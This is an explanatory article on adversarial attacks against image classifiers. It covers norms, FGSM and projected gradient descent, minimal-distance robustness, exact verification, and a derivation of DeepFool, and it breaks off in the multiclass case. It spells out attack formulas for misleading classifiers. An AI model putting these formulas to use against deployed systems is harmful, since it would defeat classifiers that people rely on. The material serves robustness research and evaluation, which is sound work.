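# Minimum-norm adversarial attacks, DeepFool, and how to measure their success against bounded attacks

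## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives the wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed the pixels of several unrelated pictures by amounts too small to notice, and the image-recognition network AlexNet then labelled all of them "ostrich".

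An attack is an algorithm that searches for such alterations. A minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool (published in 2015), looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer. A bounded attack looks for any alteration within a fixed size limit, the budget, that produces a wrong answer. For each image, a minimum-norm attack returns the size of the alteration it found, while a bounded attack returns success or failure, so it is hard to say whether an attack of one kind is better than an attack of the other.

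### From pixels to a predicted class

Here, a classifier is a function that takes a vector x of n numbers and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. In a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1 by giving class i the share exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For instance, logits of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 become 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

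In that example, the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by 0.5. If the image changes gradually in the right direction, the gap shrinks to zero, and just past that point the prediction flips. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. Ties between lower-scoring classes don't affect the prediction. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a class's region as the inputs for which its score is at least as large as every other class's score, which gives one inequality per other class. When every score is a linear function of the input, the ties between two classes form a flat surface and the region is a polyhedron, but in a deep network the surfaces are curved.

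Three image collections supply most of the inputs in this literature:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels each, so n = 784, with ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so n = 3,072, also with ten classes.
- ImageNet, in the version these experiments use, holds photographs in 1,000 classes, and n is typically above 100,000.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that most researchers test their attacks on only part of ImageNet because it is so large.

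### What the gradient gives an attacker

Training a network requires a loss J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output on input x gets further from the correct label y. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find how fast J changes as each weight changes, and training then adjusts the weights to lower J. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes how the same calculation can continue back to the input. The result is the input gradient ∇ₓJ, whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases.

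An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, usually to raise J, whereas training changes only the weights. The attacker can also take the gradient of the difference between two logits, which points towards the boundary between those two classes.

All this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and every trained weight and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, either class probabilities or just the predicted class. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend assuming white-box access when testing a defence, following the old cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse. A black-box attacker can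 often train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original model. DeepFool needs gradients, so it is a white-box attack.

A gradient describes how the score changes close to a given input. For a linear score w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so an attacker only has to compute it once to know which direction to move. In a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, so an attacker making a larger change has to decide how far to move before computing it again.

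### Measuring the change

Write r for the perturbation, the altered input minus the original. A norm turns r into a single size. The ℓp norms share one formula, ‖r‖p = (Σᵢ |rᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and four values of p matter here. Take an image of only four pixels and the perturbation r = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0):

- ℓ0 counts the values that changed, which gives 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
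- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, 0.4.

The formula covers ℓ1 and ℓ2 directly and gives ℓ∞ in the limit as p grows. ℓ0 is called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling r leaves its ℓ0 size unchanged. For any perturbation, the ℓ∞ size is at most the ℓ2 size, which is at most the ℓ1 size.

The norms can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. Compare two ways of altering an MNIST digit:

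| Change to a 784-pixel image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The faint overall shift is a tenth the size of the single white dot under ℓ∞, but larger under the other three norms. "The smallest perturbation" is therefore meaningless unless the norm is specified. The norm also affects how the altered image looks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe ℓ1 attacks as leaving salt-and-pepper specks on a few pixels, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks slightly blur the whole image.

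The reported size of a change also depends on how a paper scales and counts pixel values. Some papers use values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, and the same change has an ℓ2 length 255 times larger on the first scale. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a colour pixel once under ℓ0 even if all three of its values change. Szegedy and colleagues divided the ℓ2 length by √n, where n is the number of pixel values, so the average distortion of 0.065 that they give for one MNIST network corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.8.

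None of these norms measures what a person sees, and Carlini and Wagner decline to call any of them the best. Carlini and colleagues still defend using them, because they make the question of robustness precise and because a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. They acknowledge that resistance to small ℓp changes does not guarantee resistance to realistic attacks.

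### Targeted and untargeted, unbounded and unrestricted

A targeted attack must produce a wrong class chosen beforehand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result gives an untargeted attack, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one. With only two classes, the distinction disappears. It matters a lot on ImageNet, where some of the 999 wrong classes are much further away than others. Carlini and Wagner, who studied targeted attacks, reported results separately for the easiest, average and hardest targets. DeepFool is untargeted. Older security papers sometimes use "targeted" for attacks aimed at a particular user or input, which is why Biggio and Roli prefer to call targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted attacks "error-generic".

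Minimum-norm attacks are also called "unbounded", as in *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data. An unbounded attack minimises the norm of the perturbation without setting a limit on it, while a bounded attack maximises the loss with the norm held to at most a budget ε. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, makes the same distinction but calls the two types "minimum-norm" and "fixed-budget".

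An unrestricted attack does not limit the norm of the change it makes. It might recolour a wall in the background of a photograph, or change the hair colour in a portrait. Such a change still has an ℓ2 size, which might be very large. According to *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), researchers have used the term "unrestricted" loosely. The paper offers a definition with four conditions. No ℓp limit on the pixels can describe the alteration, human annotators must still give the picture its original label, the model must misclassify it, and human ratings of how modified the picture looks must stay within a set tolerance of the ratings for untouched pictures. The last condition is hard to meet. In tests with 346 participants, none of the six attacks produced changes that people failed to notice.

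Usage still varies. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines unrestricted adversarial examples broadly enough to include small-norm ones. DeepFool and bounded attacks both measure perturbations with a norm, but only bounded attacks fix a limit on that norm beforehand.

### Where the subject began

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter. Attacks on neural networks go back to two papers from 2013, which differed in their purposes and in what they required of an attack.

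In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published in 2013, with the later date taken from the online copy) studied a computer security problem: how easily a malicious file could evade a detector. They rejected the smallest sufficient change as a goal because, they reasoned, a small shift in the detector's threshold would easily stop an input that only just crosses the boundary. Their attack instead followed the gradient to the most confident wrong answer it could find within a fixed distance, which makes it a bounded attack. On MNIST, they made a linear classifier label a "3" as a "7" while limiting the total (ℓ1) change to 5,000 grey levels. On PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

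Their neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, probably because the output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, it succeeded far more often. The earlier failures were due to a weakness in the attack, but could have been mistaken for robustness in the classifier. Every measurement of robustness that relies on an attack carries this risk.

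While trying to understand what networks learn, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation, measured in ℓ2 norm, that would give an image a chosen label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This is a targeted minimum-norm attack, and they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. They expected visible changes to the objects or the background, but the changes were almost invisible. Random noise did far less harm. On the MNIST network, adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on about 4% of the noisy digits.

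 The network, that is, still read about 96% of the noisy digits correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for that difference and a much cheaper attack. Consider a linear score w·x with 784 weights, each of magnitude 0.05. If every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction of its own weight's sign, all the small effects add up and the score rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.14. The more input values there are, the wider this gap becomes. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them, and their fast gradient sign method acts on that assumption in a single step:

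x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The perturbation has ℓ∞ size ε, and on MNIST its ℓ2 size is up to 28ε. With ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate on MNIST to 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, a type of deep network. The method is fast because it doesn't search for a small perturbation, but its ℓ2 size at that setting is about 7, several times the 1.8 that Szegedy and colleagues needed on a different MNIST network.

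The single step is the most damaging one possible within the ℓ∞ limit for logistic regression, but it is an approximation for deep networks. As evidence against the linear explanation behind it, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one. A linear approximation can still help an attack, but this finding is a reason to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did this for bounded attacks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps and moves the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

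Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss within the budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on fast gradient sign examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

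## The smallest perturbation that changes the answer

Write k̂(x) for the class that a classifier predicts on input x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the classifier's robustness at x by its minimal distance:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

Δ(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, or equivalently the distance from x to the nearest point in another class's region. The DeepFool paper uses the ℓ2 norm, but the definition has the same form under any norm.

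A classifier of two-pixel images might predict class A inside a circle of radius 0.4 and class B outside it. For an input 0.1 from the centre, the minimal distance Δ(x) is 0.3, because the shortest way out is along the radius. At the centre, the boundary is 0.4 away in every direction, so Δ(x) = 0.4 is unique even though many perturbations achieve it.

### Where the nearest point lies

According to *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), the smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it at that point.

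The smallest perturbation r that changes the answer for an input x ends on the decision boundary. If x + r were strictly inside another class's region, that class would be ahead by some positive amount. A neural network's scores change continuously, so the class would still be ahead if r were shrunk very slightly. The shorter perturbation would also change the answer, so r would not be the smallest.

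A Lagrange multiplier shows that the smallest perturbation r meets the decision boundary at a right angle. Let c be the predicted class, k the class it ties with at the end point x + r, and g = f_c − f_k the difference between their logits. The smallest perturbation minimises ½‖r‖² subject to g(x + r) = 0. At the solution, the gradient of ½‖r‖², which is r, must be a multiple of the gradient of g, so r = −λ∇g(x + r) for some number λ. The gradient of g is perpendicular to the surface g = 0, so r is too. If r met the boundary at a slant, sliding its end point slightly along the boundary could shorten it.

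This argument only works if the boundary is smooth. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z, so their boundaries are flat pieces joined at edges and corners. Where a corner of another class's region juts out towards x, the nearest point can be the corner itself, which has no single perpendicular. The right angle also depends on measuring distance in ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the smallest perturbation that reaches a flat boundary makes the same size of change to every pixel that affects the score, even when the pixels' weights differ.

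The line from the input to a boundary point can meet the boundary at a right angle even when another boundary point is closer. In the circle example, the line from the input through the centre meets the far side at a right angle at a distance of 0.5, while the nearest boundary point is 0.3 away. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) treats measuring robustness as finding all the points that meet the right-angle condition, then choosing the closest.

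They also prove that an attacker can take the rival classes one at a time and keep the closest result, without checking for third classes. The surface on which c and k tie includes points where some third class scores higher than both, and those points are not on the decision boundary. Including them doesn't change the minimum distance. On the straight line from x to such a point, c starts with the highest score and ends below the third class, so it must stop being the highest at a point closer to x.

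### Ties and the extra push

Two classes tie exactly on the boundary, and the prediction there depends on how the software breaks ties. If the tie goes to the original class, a perturbation must cross the boundary to change the answer. No such perturbation is the smallest, because one that goes half as far past the boundary also works, just as there is no smallest number greater than 0.3. The "min" in the definition should then strictly be an infimum, a value that the perturbation sizes approach without having to reach it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) counts a tie as a success, which avoids this problem, and the rest of this section does the same unless it says otherwise.

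DeepFool often converges to a point on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. An attack that must return an image with a different predicted class has to go past that point, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. For example, a perturbation of length 0.300 becomes one of length 0.306.

### The bounded problem holds the same information

A bounded attack maximises J(θ, x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε. *AttackBench* presents this and the minimum-norm problem as two ways to trade off making the classifier confidently wrong against keeping the change small.

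A bounded attack is perfect if it finds a wrong answer within the budget whenever one exists. An attack that perfectly maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can fail to do this. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. With three classes, the correct one listed first, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 produce a higher cross-entropy than 0.45, 0.55 and 0. Only the second set is a mistake, and the attack could miss it by preferring the first. Maximising the best rival's lead over the correct class c, max f_k − f_c over all k ≠ c, avoids this problem because that lead is zero or more exactly when the answer is wrong or tied.

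For an input that the classifier gets right, a perfect bounded attack succeeds at budget ε exactly when Δ(x) ≤ ε. The proof has two short halves:

- Suppose Δ(x) ≤ ε. Some perturbation of size Δ(x) changes the answer, and it fits within the budget, so a perfect attack finds either that perturbation or another that works.
- Suppose the attack succeeds. It has found a perturbation of size at most ε that changes the answer. No such perturbation is smaller than Δ(x), so Δ(x) ≤ ε.

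If ties do not count as successes, the condition becomes Δ(x) < ε. The two versions differ only when the budget ε equals the minimal distance Δ(x).

Knowing Δ(x) therefore answers the bounded question for every budget. Conversely, Δ(x) is the smallest budget at which a perfect bounded attack succeeds, so a binary search over budgets can find it. If Δ(x) is between 0 and 1, the search tries a budget of 0.5, keeps the half that must contain Δ(x), and repeats. Ten trials narrow the range to about 0.001, whereas a single trial shows only whether Δ(x) is above the budget tried. Over a whole test set, the share of images with Δ(x) ≤ ε is the success rate of a perfect attack at ε, and the success rates at all budgets form the robustness curve.

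### Hard cases for the definition

The definition compares the classifier's new answer with its old answer, not with the true label. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the smallest change that alters its answer may turn it to "cat", and Δ(x) is then the distance to a correct answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) instead requires the classifier's label for the perturbed image to differ from the true label. A misclassified image already meets that condition, so its distance is zero.

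For an accurate classifier, measuring the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label gives nearly the same average distance as measuring the smallest one that makes the prediction differ from the true label. But CaffeNet, one of the ImageNet networks on which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool, had a test error of 42.6%. If all its test images were equally far from the boundary, switching to the true label would cut the average distance by 42.6%, because misclassified images would have a distance of zero. Success rates count errors against the true label, so minimal distances must also be measured against it if the two are to be compared.

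The original definition doesn't limit pixel values, so x + r can have pixels darker than black. For example, if class A's lead over class B is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.4, the lead at the image (0.5, 0.1) is 1.5. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation is (−0.18, −0.24), with a length of 0.30, but it would lower the second pixel to −0.14. Clipping that pixel to zero leaves class A ahead. The smallest valid perturbation is about (−0.37, −0.10), with a length of 0.38, and it isn't perpendicular to the boundary. Tjeng and colleagues include the pixel range as a constraint, as does *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). This constraint can increase the distance but never reduce it, and the distance is infinite if no valid image gets a different label.

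Suppose x is at a distance of 1 from a long flat boundary on its right, with a small round island of another class on its left. The island has a radius of 0.1 and its centre is 0.5 away, so Δ(x) = 0.4. In two dimensions, about 6% of the directions from x lead to the island. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a ball with the same radius and distance takes up less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the directions. Δ(x) can therefore be small even when almost every small change to x is harmless. If the gradient at x points to the right, an attack that follows it will also miss the island, reach the flat boundary and return a distance of 1 instead of 0.4.

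The definition does not require the altered picture to keep its meaning. Even a perfect classifier has a finite minimal distance, because enough changes turn a "3" into a real "8", and the classifier is then right to change its answer. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each value by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Any classifier gives that grey image a single label, so every image it labels differently has an ℓ∞ distance of at most 0.5. When Δ(x) is large, someone has to look at the altered picture to tell whether the new label is an error.

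### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation r that changes the answer, then Δ(x) ≤ ‖r‖, because Δ(x) is the size of the smallest such perturbation. The attack cannot show that no smaller one exists. Scionis and colleagues note that this holds for every minimum-norm attack. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest result can tighten the bound, but the gap between the bound and Δ(x) remains unknown.

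Bounded attacks also give only an upper bound on Δ(x). If an attack succeeds at ε, then Δ(x) ≤ ε, but if it fails, a smaller perturbation than ε might still change the answer. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing projected gradient descent with an exact method on four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to resist a different ℓ∞ budget. For every test image, the exact method determined whether an adversarial example existed within the bound.

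| Budget ε | Errors found by projected gradient descent | True share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At the largest budget, the attack missed about a fifth of the images on which the network could fail. It was far more likely to miss an image whose minimal distance was close to ε, for which few perturbations within the budget change the network's answer.

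A lower bound on Δ(x) requires a proof. An incomplete verifier takes the set of outputs that the network can produce within a budget and encloses it in a larger set that is easier to analyse. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the network can't produce one within that budget, so the budget is a lower bound on Δ(x). If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that output. These bounds can be loose. On the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues studied, the best lower bound under ℓ∞ was less than half the true minimum.

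### Computing the true minimum

A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues built one by writing the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only the ReLU units need special treatment. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output v satisfies

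v ≥ z, v ≥ 0, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 0 forces v to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces v to equal z, so the switch a reproduces the two halves of the ReLU exactly. The solver minimises the size of r subject to these constraints, the pixel limits and the requirement that the label be wrong. It branches on the switches and discards any branch that cannot beat the best perturbation found so far. When no branches remain, it has proved that this perturbation is the smallest that works.

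With m switches there are up to 2ᵐ combinations. A unit whose input can't change sign needs no switch, so the running time depends more on the number of undecided units, those whose input can change sign, than on the size of the network. Two MNIST networks each had 4,804 units. At ε = 0.1, one averaged 121 undecided units and 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and 136 seconds. A small budget shortens the running time by keeping each unit's input within a narrow range. When Tjeng and colleagues ignored the budget while calculating those ranges for the faster network, the average time rose to 58 seconds.

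This explains why their largest results concern the bounded question. Their verifier handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at ε = 8/255 and reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. That network's training had made it easier to verify, and it misclassified 73% of unaltered test images. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes mixed-integer solving as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for large networks with ordinary training.

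In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used binary search to find the distance to the closest adversarial example to within 0.001. They started from an adversarial example made by the Carlini and Wagner attack, then repeatedly used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to check whether a closer one existed. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units. They tried to turn each of ten images into all nine other digits, which gave 90 targeted searches per norm. Only 38 finished under ℓ∞ and 6 under ℓ1.

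In the 38 searches that finished, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average true minimum was 0.038. In some cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. A small initial step towards the true solution was enough for gradient descent to find it, whereas random initial steps helped little. The comparison leaves out the 52 searches that timed out, which may have been harder for the attack as well.

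Exact distances also let researchers test a defence without relying on any attack. Carlini and colleagues applied adversarial training to the same small network and compared the minimal distances in the 35 cases where the search finished both before and after training. The average rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a real improvement, but the distance shrank in seven cases.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) used the solver of Tjeng and colleagues to produce a much larger set of exact ℓ∞ distances. It covered about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine networks per dataset with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours, or about one per image and network. The solver failed to prove the minimum to the required precision for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Where it succeeded,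 the smallest perturbation found by a pool of six attacks and random noise was on average 4.1% larger than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that a varied pool comes close to the minimum on small networks. However, the CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 56% of unaltered images correctly, and nobody can run the same check on a large modern classifier.

Some of the computation seems unavoidable. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed example is quick, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. This is a worst-case result, so the problem can be much easier for particular networks.

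### Exact verification in 2025 and 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) both still describe verification as an open problem. α,β-CROWN won both years. It combines fast bounds on each unit with the kind of branching search used in mixed-integer solvers. The 2026 runner-up was vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

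The networks are far larger than those of 2017, but the questions are narrow. For each one, the tool must decide within a time limit whether a stated set of inputs contains a counterexample. In 2026 the tools had 100 seconds per image for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and takes ImageNet photographs. The organisers set 18 questions about it with a total limit of six hours, and some allowed a change to only one pixel. The vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters because their proposers had cut down the architecture to make verification feasible.

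Ties also cause trouble here because verifiers and ordinary network software round numbers differently, so an example very close to the boundary may be misclassified in one program and not in another. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to break the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof that no counterexample existed and a supposed counterexample could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 rules no longer allow any tolerance on the input. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof.

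Finding Δ(x) takes a series of these yes-or-no questions. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) still describes binary search over repeated verifier runs as the standard approach, and speeds it up by reusing results between runs. If the verifier has ruled out a combination of unit states for a large budget, the same combination is impossible for any smaller budget, so later runs can skip it. The method clearly outperformed separate runs on MNIST. Complete verifiers are still hard to scale to larger problems. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to their exponential running time, and *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) says they generally require too much computation to be practical.

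Alexandr and colleagues compute the nearest boundary point exactly, without binary search, for networks whose units compute powers such as z² instead of ReLUs. The conditions for a nearest point are then polynomial equations. Their algorithm finds all the isolated solutions, including complex ones, and keeps the closest real one. But the upper bound on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of input values, which is 784 even for an MNIST digit.

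## How DeepFool finds a small perturbation

Exact solvers are too slow for large networks, so DeepFool approximates the minimal distance. When every score is a linear function of the input, a short formula gives the smallest perturbation exactly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply that formula to a linear approximation of the network, move the input, build a new approximation at the new point, and repeat until the predicted class changes.

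### A flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes can use a single score, f(x) = w·x + b. It predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the decision boundary is the flat surface f(x) = 0. Adding a perturbation r to x changes the score by w·r, so x + r lies on the boundary exactly when w·r = −f(x).

Many perturbations satisfy that equation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖r‖, shows how short they can be: none that reaches the boundary has an ℓ2 length below |f(x)|/‖w‖. Only a perturbation parallel to w attains that length, because the two sides of the inequality are equal only for parallel vectors. The multiple of w that satisfies w·r = −f(x) is

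r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This perturbation moves x perpendicular to the boundary, to its orthogonal projection on the boundary. For the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.4 at the image (0.5, 0.1), the perturbation is −1.5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.18, −0.24), the same as in the earlier example without pixel limits.

Multiplying the score by 10 doesn't change r. Both f(x) and w become ten times larger, so their product and ‖w‖² each become a hundred times larger, and the two factors cancel. A large score therefore means that an input is far from the boundary only if the score changes slowly as the input moves.

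### A curved boundary

A neural network's score is not linear, but close to any given input its tangent plane is a good approximation. At the current input xᵢ, the approximate score after a further perturbation r is f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r. The gradient now plays the part of w, and DeepFool moves to the nearest point where the approximation is zero:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

DeepFool then recomputes the score and gradient at xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ and takes another step, stopping when the score changes sign. It returns the sum of all the steps as the perturbation.

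The circular boundary from earlier, with class A inside a radius of 0.4 and class B outside, illustrates the steps. The score is f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.16, with x measured from the centre. The input starts in class B at a distance of 1 from the centre, ignoring pixel limits, so the minimal distance to the boundary is 0.6. The score at the start is 0.84 and the gradient has length 2, so the first step moves the input 0.84 / 2 = 0.42 towards the centre.

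| Steps taken | Distance from the centre | Distance left to the boundary | Length of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.6000 | 0.4200 |
| 1 | 0.5800 | 0.1800 | 0.1521 |
| 2 | 0.4279 | 0.0279 | 0.0270 |
| 3 | 0.4009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

Each step falls short because the score is steeper at the current input than it is closer to the circle, so the tangent plane reaches zero before the score does. With exact arithmetic, the input would keep approaching the boundary without ever crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, which lengthens it from 0.6 to 0.612 and puts the input just inside the circle.

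### Newton's method with more unknowns than equations

If the input had only one value, DeepFool's step would be −f(x)/f′(x), the step in Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. An image has hundreds or thousands of values but only one equation constrains them, so the problem is underdetermined and a whole surface of inputs solves it. The linear approximation also has infinitely many solutions, so DeepFool needs a rule for choosing one.

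Choosing the shortest step gives the normal flow algorithm. Walker and Watson (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*, write it for a system of equations F(x) = 0 as

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − F′(xᵢ)⁺ F(xᵢ)

Here F′ is the matrix of derivatives, and the superscript + denotes its pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest solution of the linearised equations. For a single equation, the pseudo-inverse is ∇f/‖∇f‖², and the formula becomes DeepFool's step for two classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out this connection and note that the step is a form of gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size.

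Walker and Watson prove that the method converges to a solution under three conditions. For one equation, these mean that the gradient changes smoothly, its length stays above some positive number, and the starting score is close enough to zero. If the gradient's rate of change is also bounded, the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the error before it. The table above shows this effect, with the remaining distance falling from 0.18 to 0.028 and then to 0.0009. *Directional Newton methods in n variables* (Levin and Ben-Israel, 2001) shows that Newton steps in directions close to the gradient also converge quadratically.

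Neither result guarantees that the boundary point reached is the nearest one. Walker and Watson stress that the solutions may not be isolated, so we cannot say in advance which one the method will reach. Each normal flow step is perpendicular to the surface where the score equals its current value, while the smallest perturbation must be perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point where it ends. These two directions usually differ when the score is curved.

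ReLU networks also break the smoothness condition, because the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Between those jumps the network is linear, so DeepFool's first step from x is exactly the smallest perturbation if no unit switches anywhere within that step's length of x.

### Many classes

With more than two classes, DeepFool has to decide which rival to approach. Let c be the class that the network predicts for the original input. For every other class k, define the logit gap and the gradient difference at the current input:

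f′ₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ)

w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ)

While c is still the predicted class, every gap is negative or zero. If the logits are linear, the surface where k and c tie is |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖ from the input, by the same projection as before. The smallest perturbation moves the input to the nearest of these surfaces.

Suppose an input x = (3, 4) belongs to class 1 of a linear classifier with three classes:

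| Rival | Logit gap | Gradient difference | Length of gradient difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | −2 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.4 |
| Class 3 | −1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Class 3 has the second-highest logit, but class 2 is nearer because its gap to class 1, though twice as large, closes five times as fast. The perturbation is (2/25) × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4. It raises the logit of class 2 relative to that of class 1 by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2, which makes the two equal, while class 3 remains 0.76 behind class 1. The 2% push then puts class 2 ahead by 0.04.

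An attacker who targeted the second choice would take the step (1, 0). Two-thirds of the way along, the classifier would already have switched to class 2.

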